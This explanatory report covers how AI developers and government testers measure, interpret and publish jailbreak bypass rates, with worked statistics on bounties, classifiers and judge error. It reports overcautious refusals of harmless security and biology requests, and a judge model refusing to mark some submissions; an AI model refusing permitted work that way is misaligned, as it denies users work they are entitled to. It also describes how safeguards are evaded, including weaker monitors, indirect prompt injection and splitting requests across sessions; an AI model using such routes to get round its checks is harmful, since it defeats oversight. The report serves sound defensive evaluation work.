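# Publishing Safeguard Test Results and Bypass Rates for AI Models

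## Safeguards, the tests that try to break them, and the choice of what to publish

Safeguards are the measures companies take to try to stop people from using their public AI models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Some are built into the model, some are placed around it, and some act on a user's account after the conversation has ended. None of them works every time, so developers and governments have authorized testers attack them and count how often the attacks succeed. The attack success rate, or bypass rate, is the share of attempts that get the forbidden answer. Whoever has the results must decide how much to disclose, when, and to whom.

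### One request and the layers it meets

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model itself by teaching it to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help growing a dangerous virus. It works well on plain requests and much less well on strange ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other protection blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts.

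A misuse classifier, a separate AI system that only spots and blocks dangerous content, may also read the request. Anthropic trains its classifiers on many example prompts and answers, which Claude generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a two-stage design. Fast classifiers check whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or hacking, and they pass anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block it. This saves computing power, but the reasoning model never checks a message that none of the fast classifiers flags.

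Classifiers also produce false positives, blocking harmless requests. Developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. A blocked request to Claude Fable 5 goes to a weaker model instead.

Even if the virus question is worded innocently enough to pass, a classifier on the answer can still catch what the model writes back. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, pauses the output when that activity looks dangerous, and runs a second check before releasing or blocking it. These safeguards are vulnerable when the monitor is less capable than the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found little link between a model's general ability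 and its resistance to attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 warns that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if a weaker monitor cannot follow the exchange.

In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of the 10,000 prompts succeeded against the model alone. Adding classifiers to check both requests and answers cut that to 4.4%, a reduction of about 95%.

The last layer works after the model has responded. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts that the real-time ones missed. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and can move them to a stricter setting, cut off some capabilities, or ban them. By then the user may already have the answer. A user can also spread individually harmless steps over several sessions and accounts, which OpenAI lists among the threats it plans for.

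Layering safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different prompts. If refusal training misses one attack in ten, a classifier misses one in twenty, and the misses are unrelated, one attack in 200 gets through both. If the same prompts get past both, the figure can be as high as one in twenty. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. When a researcher reported a bypass, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that overcoming the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers around it.

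Little of this protects an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and leave the classifiers off, and the developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. The distinction matters because someone attempting a serious project with many steps, such as making a weapon, would need help repeatedly, and a trick that works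 once would not help them much.

Anthropic adds a milder category for cybersecurity called the minor jailbreak. It reaches only into the safety margin and produces material the company thinks is unlikely to do harm.

Testers have no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". In a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting working attacks, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Its public challenge in February 2025 had eight questions. A later Anthropic safeguards document sets the threshold at a majority of the questions within a domain. AISI looks for attacks that extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Applying even a fixed threshold can require judgement. Four entrants in the 2025 challenge obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic ruled that one had a universal jailbreak, one was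 borderline and two did not qualify. Readers therefore need to know which threshold the tester used to interpret a headline such as "no universal jailbreak found".

### Who attacks, and who holds the results

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with permission. The developer's own red team usually knows the most about the target. OpenAI's red team, for example, can read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which no customer sees. The developer owns the results and decides what goes into the system card. Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 are in-house.

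Developers also hire outside experts. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards through a special interface that showed which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria, which required that the model give significantly more forbidden help and still be able to do the work. In a separate test, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Both findings come from OpenAI's summary in its own card.

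Government institutes are more independent of the developer, though they still rely on it for access. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off selected protections so that testers could probe the safeguards one at a time. AISI publishes in its own name but passes the details of its attacks to the company concerned.

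Bug bounties and public challenges let outsiders test safeguards. In Anthropic's bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying for rewards of up to $15,000, and none of them found a single method that got the system to answer all ten questions. The public challenge that followed used a different version of the system and drew 339 people who passed at least one question. That version withstood their attempts for five days, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four winners. Anthropic wrote the rules, judged the entries and published the results for both the bounty and the challenge.

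Automated search replaces human attackers with programs that write attacks, check the response and try again. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its search on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only those used by the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. Governments also use automated search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

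The cheapest test is a fixed benchmark, in which a tester runs the same list of harmful requests or attack prompts against each new model. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark such as HarmBench, but readers can't check how difficult a developer's private one is.

### Five levels of detail

The holder of a result can release it at roughly five levels of detail.

1. **That a test took place.** Anthropic wrote that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It gave no figure from CAISI's tests.
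2. **An overall rate.** The 4.4% from Anthropic's 2025 test is one number for one system and one large pile of prompts.
3. **Rates by model, type of harm or attack category** (a group of jailbreaks that work in a similar way). OpenAI's card for Astra has a table of five models against five kinds of harm. Astra refused 98.2% of the attack prompts about severe biological harm and 91.5% of those about hacking. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, refused 73.0% and 87.5%.
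4. **A description of the method.** After its 2025 challenge Anthropic listed the broad families of strategy that had worked best, with a phrase or so on each.
5. **The working prompts.** With these, a reader can repeat the attack without understanding it. OpenAI asks its hired testers for the full record of each attack so that its engineers can reproduce and fix the weakness.

The publisher also chooses whether to name the model and who gets to read the result. OpenAI wrote an internal safeguards report for the people who approved Astra's launch, and the public card is a summary that leaves out information attackers could use. OpenAI showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to a few trusted outsiders.

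### From colours to names

AISI did not name the models in its first published technical results. The trade body techUK (2024) had reported that February that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only selected results. The first results came in May 2024, when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute. It tested five public models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and attacked the safeguards of all but Yellow. Without any attack, most of them rarely complied with harmful questions, though Green did so on up to 28% of the institute's private set. The testers then tuned one simple attack for each model on a small group of questions and tried it on others. Each of the four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on harmless questions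 about similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers could also have been correct. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model, while the public could see that all four had weak safeguards but not who had developed them.

After that, some published results named the models and others didn't. The business magazine Raconteur counted two detailed AISI evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, against 22 models that the institute had tested without naming them. Anthropic named its own model in the 2025 classifier results. AISI's report that December still compared two unnamed models. An expert broke the safeguards of one in 10 minutes, while the other, released six months later, took more than seven hours. In 2026 AISI published an evaluation that named GPT-5.5, but it covered the model's hacking ability, not its safeguards. That September, OpenAI's *Path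 to Astra* (2026) gave refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks for two named models, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The fuller table in the system card included some unflattering results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of just 5.8% on one set of biology attacks. OpenAI attributes that rate to the prompts, which came from attackers built to beat earlier GPT models, and to the test leaving out the classifiers that protect the product.

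### The disagreement over publishing

The case for publishing is that developers mostly test and grade their own work, and published numbers give outsiders something to check. When it set up the institute, the UK government argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable each is. This comparison would not have been possible if the developers had only announced that testing had gone well.

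An overall rate may not be enough for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about as well as two earlier models on a public jailbreak benchmark in 2025, yet several groups of researchers reported breaking it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Those reports don't necessarily conflict with the benchmark score. Davies says that it is hard to follow the state of jailbreaking from outside because system cards, academic papers and social media posts conflict, and he attributes much of the confusion to uneven protection. His team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harms. Rates by type of harm would reveal this gap, which a single average hides.

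Published results would also show attackers where a model is weak. An attacker who learns that a model is weak on one kind of request knows where to start, and the weakness remains until the developer fixes it. A description of the bypass method helps attackers more. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a technique the full score for "discoverability" if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a method can by itself raise the jailbreak's severity on that scale.

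Whether to publish a bypass rate depends largely on how much the number alone would help an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 59% means that about four in ten of OpenAI's cyber attack prompts got past the model alone. It does not identify those prompts, and anyone with an account can already try their own attacks. But OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. If a safeguard mainly delays attackers, a hint that shortens their search does some damage even when it contains no attack. The dispute is over whether that damage is large enough to justify withholding the results from outsiders.

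## How a bypass rate is measured and what it can show

The more outsiders could learn from a test result, the more they lose when a developer withholds it. Testers use five main measures, and a safeguard can do well on one and badly on another.

- The attack success rate describes how a safeguard copes with one particular set of attacks. It depends on what the tester counts as an attempt, which can be a single message, a whole conversation, or everything one person tries against one question.
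- Hours to the first universal jailbreak measure how much work someone needs to find a method they can reuse. Some testers add up everybody's hours, including those of people who found nothing, while others count only the hours of whoever succeeded.
- The number of jailbreaks found is a count of known holes. It tends to rise with the amount of testing, so testers sometimes divide it by the number of attempts.
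- The cost to find one converts labour, computing and access into money, which helps in judging what kind of attacker could afford it.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, and it measures what legitimate users give up. A system that refused every request would have a bypass rate of zero.

### Three tests of one safeguard

Anthropic ran its bug bounty, automated test and public challenge on different versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and under different rules, so their results are not directly comparable.

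| | Bug bounty | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten, on chemical weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| System under attack | Early prototype | Later, less strict version | Later version, left unchanged all week |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, picked from 800 applicants | 10,000 machine-written prompts | Anyone; 339 people passed at least one question |
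| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | One run through the prompts | About 3,700 hours |
| When an answer counted | At least half the score of an unprotected model's answer | At least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, two of them harmful | Enough detail in common with an unprotected model's answer |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

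To grade the bounty reports, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned those answers into a checklist. A judge model, an AI system that decides whether an answer counts as a bypass, scored each report against the checklist. When an answer needed at least half the unprotected model's score to count, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so any average over the ten depends on which questions Anthropic chose.

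The "over 3,000 hours" figure is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, and got a central estimate of 4,720 with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It warns that the self-reports may push the estimate up.

Two details weaken the bounty's result. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate Anthropic concedes was impractical. One report also appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the same error in a live product would have given an attacker the answers.

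The system in the automated test was much closer to a product a company could sell. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise too small to distinguish from chance, and added 23.7% to computing costs. The 4.4% bypass rate has a sampling error of about 0.4 points either way, based on 10,000 prompts. That margin applies only to prompts like those tested, and real attackers may send quite different ones.

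Anthropic also replayed a random tenth of the bounty participants' queries against several versions of the model, and the results show how much a bypass rate depends on the choice of prompts. About 14% of these queries succeeded against a model with refusal training and no classifiers, compared with 86% of the machine-written prompts. Against a model with both classifiers, 0.5% of the bounty queries succeeded. The difference between the 14% and the 86% is probably due mainly to how Anthropic assembled the two sets. It had removed machine-written prompts that failed even against a model without safeguards, but it did not filter the bounty queries this way. Only about 16% of the bounty queries worked on a model with no safety training, partly because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

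Anthropic notes that the public challenge was easier for attackers than real life. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, though it would have updated them in a live product.

A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported the 4.4% figure alongside a "bug bounty program" in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That result matches the public challenge. Participants in the 2025 bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, but they were testing a much stricter prototype. Someone who read only this later summary could not tell that there were two contests.

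### The 2026 successor

The next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, screens the model's internal activity with a detector that needs little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Anthropic compared it with three other designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's score. It divided each count by the number of attempts because some designs had faced far more testing than others.

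| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. It also cost far less to run than the other three versions. Its vulnerability discovery rate was less than a third of the last generation's, but that comparison is based on only 14 vulnerabilities across both systems. If the two systems were equally hard to break, testers would still find at most one of the 14 in the production version about 15% of the time by chance.

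Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Anthropic found that the samples improved the submissions, so the later systems may have faced better attacks. If so, the table understates the improvement by an unknown amount.

The reported drop in false positives also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the last-generation system in Anthropic's table. Two of the intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

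This work also shows that two ways of counting hours can give very different results. Four of the jailbreaks against the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. At the pace of the production version's testers, the full 695,000 attempts would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours for each of those four jailbreaks. The 27-hour average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it is a poor guide to how long an attacker should expect to spend.

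### Trying again

Most people who want a forbidden answer will try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.4%, a single attempt fails 95.6% of the time. If attempts are independent, ten in a row all fail about 64% of the time, and fifty about 11%. An attacker with fifty tries would get through at least once about 89% of the time.

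Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that 4.4% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who sends the same prompt fifty times then has a 4.4% chance of success, the same as if they had sent it once. Fifty variations on one trick may do little better, because a classifier that recognises the trick will block most of them. People can improve their chances by learning from refusals and changing what they send, or by looking for an easier question, though the developer may notice a run of blocked requests and ban the account. The 89% figure is best read as a warning that a small bypass rate can add up over many attempts. Forecasting a particular attacker's success would require evidence about how that attacker works.

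An attacker usually needs many answers to complete a serious project, which helps the defender. In a simplified model, Anthropic assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers falls to 0.6%. If the attacker gets three independent tries at each step and can recognise a good answer, that chance rises to about 52%. Anthropic argues that novices often can't tell which answers are good.

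A contest in the spring of 2025 produced a low bypass rate even though every model failed repeatedly. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, held it with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping site, break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Just over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and together they produced every forbidden behaviour.

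The paper's own overall rate is 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can hold many attempts. Direct requests to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1%. A defender who reads only the overall rate would miss that the agents were much more vulnerable to indirect attacks.

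The organisers then collected 4,700 of the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most were close to 100% with ten. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that a single success can be enough to compromise a whole system. For an agent with access to medical records, the 3.4% is therefore less useful than the near-100% rate under repeated attack.

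*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which no attack succeeded against some combinations of model and behaviour. That result covers only the attacks people tried, so its strength depends on how many they tried and how good those attacks were.

### Finding nothing in 1,000 hours

Anthropic announced at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as ITPro reported. The observed rate of discovery was zero, but the true rate could be higher.

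Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So a search of T hours that finds nothing rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about

3 / T per hour

For 1,000 hours of work, the upper limit is 0.003 universal jailbreaks per hour, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show that. The same calculation for the 3,000 hours of the 2025 bounty gives an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours.

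Counting attempts instead of hours leads to a similar conclusion. The Fable bounty received about 100,000 attempts. Against Anthropic's last-generation weapons classifiers, 695,000 attempts produced four universal jailbreaks. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce none about 56% of the time. The subjects and marking rules differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a bounty of this size could not reliably distinguish a very strong safeguard from one that people had already broken several times.

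The formula also assumes that a success is equally likely in every hour of testing. The public challenge of 2025 is evidence against this, since it went five days without a complete success and then had four in two days. More importantly, λ is specific to the testers. The limit applies to real attackers only if they are no more skilled than the bounty's participants and have no better tools or access.

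That is a strong assumption for Fable 5. According to the system card Anthropic published at launch, participants in the public bounty attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. They had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself produced no jailbreak, but it drew only 2,000 submissions.

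AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. AISI cautioned against using its timings to compare Fable 5's safeguards with others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Its partial success doesn't contradict the bounty's result, but it strongly suggests that AISI accomplishes more in an hour than an average bounty participant does.

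Anthropic had already seen this gap with the two-stage version of its weapons classifiers. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on every question, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. After Fable 5 launched, a bypass found outside these tests led to the model's suspension.

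### When the judge is wrong

Reading 10,000 answers by hand is slow, so testers usually leave the marking to a judge model. It will miss some real bypasses and count some safe answers as bypasses. Let s be the share of real bypasses that it catches and f the share of safe answers that it miscounts. If the true bypass rate is t, the judge will report

r = t × s + (1 − t) × f

and solving for the true rate gives

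t = (r − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI judges.

If a judge catches 90% of real bypasses and wrongly counts 3% of safe answers as bypasses, a reported rate of 5% implies a corrected rate of (5 − 3) / (90 − 3), or about 2.3%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, that means about 23 real bypasses, of which the judge catches about 21. It also wrongly counts about 29 of the 977 safe answers, so more than half of the 50 reported bypasses are false positives.

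When bypasses are rare, f affects the corrected rate much more than s does, because there are so many safe answers to miscount. If the judge in the example caught only 80% of real bypasses, the corrected rate would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. If s stayed at its original value but the judge miscounted 1% of safe answers instead of 3%, the corrected rate would rise from 2.3% to 4.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern for AI systems that label rule-breaking content.

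To use the correction, testers first have to measure s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a separate set of answers and checking the judge against their labels. The set needs to be fairly large. If a tester checks 200 safe answers and finds that the judge miscounted six, the estimate for f is 3%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. In the example above, that uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.4%. The problem is worse with a weak judge, because s and f are closer together. This makes the bottom of the fraction smaller, so small errors in either value have a large effect on the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the point where the correction becomes unstable.

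A reported bypass rate of zero may only mean that the judge missed every bypass. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people identified. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate unless people have also checked a sample.

The formula doesn't account for the incentive in bug bounties, where participants get paid for whatever the judge accepts. Anthropic found that the best reports in its 2025 bounty had mostly exploited the marking. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through length. Anthropic believes many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's. A value of f measured on ordinary answers would be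 too low for answers like these.

The judge in the public challenge, a version of Claude, had a different fault. Anthropic found that it had refused to mark about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results. Anthropic also re-marked the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. A few wrong marks hardly affect an average over thousands of submissions, but a single one could determine whether a contest records a universal jailbreak.

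Even a correctly scored "success" can overstate how useful a jailbreak is, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a benchmark of expert-level science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32.3% under two different jailbreaks. A judge that checks only for dangerous subject matter would count an answer under either jailbreak as a full success, even though the science would often be wrong.

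### What a rate needs beside it

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things. The cases above bear them out. A reader needs at least the following before putting two rates side by side:

- The exact version of the model and its safeguards, and whether testers attacked the product itself or a stand-in.
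- Who the testers were and what access they had, including automation, feedback on their answers and the ability to retry after a block.
- How much effort they made, in hours and attempts, with a definition of an attempt.
- What counted as a success: how much detail, on how many questions, and whether one method had to work on all of them.
- How often the judge was wrong in each direction, according to people who checked a sample.
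- How many harmless requests the same system blocked at the same settings.

The refusal rate on harmless prompts needs as much care as the bypass rate. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts sent through its programming interface. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that security researchers had a very different experience. One at IBM complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks, such as reading a blog post, if they had any connection to cybersecurity. Both accounts can be accurate. Anthropic's prompts covered 16 areas of its usage policy, so blocks on security work could easily have little effect on the average. Fable 5 also passes many blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and if that model answers, the test doesn't count a refusal.

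The launch claim for Fable 5 is more modest and more useful once the missing details are included. Bounty participants without programming access made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours on an older model with similar safeguards. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. The system card includes all these details, but its account of the bounty gives no error rate for the judging and no false-positive rate for the safeguards the participants attacked.

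## What developers and government testers report, and what readers can check

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies tested their safeguards using their own staff, automated attackers and outside firms, and both reported encouraging results. But they measured such different things that readers can't tell from the cards which model is harder to misuse.

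| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Refusal rates for five sets of attack prompts, with the classifiers off | A chart of results against an automated attacker, with the safeguards on |
| Effort | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search; no hours for the four outside firms | 74 hours for one outside firm; over 6,700 prompts for another |
| What counted as success | Significantly more forbidden help from a model that can still do the work | Completing a set hacking task; for jailbreaks in general, a four-part severity scale |
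| Outside testers' findings | No qualifying jailbreak from four firms; SecureBio's refusal rates | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks, which Anthropic reviewed |
| False positives | Rates for harmless biology requests | Charts of blocked defensive security work |
| Failures left open | New hacking jailbreaks, with mitigations still under test | Four working exploits built with help from a second model |

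OpenAI ran its attack prompts on the model alone and notes that the finished product has further protection. Anthropic tested the complete system with an automated attacker, an AI model without safeguards that simulated a human red-teamer. The attacker could call the target up to 400 times, was notified whenever the safeguards blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task had a goal that a program could check, such as sending stolen data out of a test system, so the result depended much less on a judge model.

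Anthropic had removed two tasks from the test and added seven since its previous report, so it also retested three older models. Readers can therefore compare scores from the same version of the test. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

The effort figures are harder to use. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, compared with 200,000 for Astra. These figures don't establish that Astra got less than a third of the testing, because Astra's figure covers only one portion of the search that OpenAI measured, and OpenAI says its newer attack programs get more out of each hour.

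### Eleven candidate breaks

Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed everything the model had done. One case was ordinary work to find and fix a flaw. In the other ten, the model had answered individually harmless requests. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one because a second, less capable AI model supplied the critical steps.

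The count of successes is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 has to build the exploit by itself, and four if it is enough that an attacker who uses Fable 5.1 ends up with one. Real attackers can use as many models as they like, which favours the second count. Anthropic, however, expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, the four exploits are little evidence of how well the safeguards work. Testers could check this by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone for the same number of hours, but the card includes no such test. Still, Anthropic gives enough detail for a reader to make either count, which would have been impossible if it had reported only "no universal jailbreak".

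In the other outside tests, 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable in an attack. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on only two questions, both dual-use. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% on such questions, at 95% confidence.

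Anthropic's main claim is that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its draft severity framework scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is strong on all four. The claim could therefore be true even if there were a jailbreak that was powerful but hard to find, or easy to find but narrow. Anthropic makes the same claim about Fable 5, even though a bypass had led to that model's suspension. Secrecy lowers the fourth score, so a jailbreak that a hired tester finds will tend to be rated less severe than the same jailbreak posted online.

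OpenAI's testers use ExploitBench to check that a jailbroken model can still do hacking work. In this public benchmark, a model builds attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. This is an improvement on counting forbidden words. But OpenAI doesn't name the four firms, say how many hours they worked or describe what fell short of the criteria. If Trajectory Labs had reported its results this way, all 11 of its candidates might have gone unmentioned.

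### What legitimate users lose

Astra's improved safety on biology came with more refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's test, the model wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's test, which ran with more of the safeguards on, showed a larger rise, from 1% to 4.7%. The card's opening summary, however, reports fewer unnecessary refusals. These findings can both be true because the summary covers many sensitive topics and biology is a small part of them, but a biologist who read only the summary would expect the opposite of the biology results.

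OpenAI reports which security tasks its safeguards block. Defenders often build a small demonstration attack to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. This is more informative than an average refusal rate because it shows which job the safeguard blocks and who can get an exemption. Anthropic charts how much defensive coding work its classifiers block, and reports much less blocking for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, but more than for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking ability.

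Anthropic drew the examples of vulnerability research in one of these tests from traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked out. If the probes overlook some kind of request, that kind will also be missing from the test, and the measured block rate will look better than the true one.

False-positive figures also need a bypass rate next to them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the blocked requests may well have been innocent, but readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether the looser filter is also easier to bypass. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a section on attacks against the hacking safeguards but none on attacks against the biology safeguards, which are the same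 as Fable 5's, according to the card's summary.

### How good is good enough?

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new model's protections in biology and cybersecurity as "strong" and leaves the details to another long system card. Anthropic reports that the model's biology scores have risen but are not yet high enough to trigger the next level of precautions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a blog series that examines such cards closely, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it is unclear what score would have been high enough, a complaint that applies well beyond this card.

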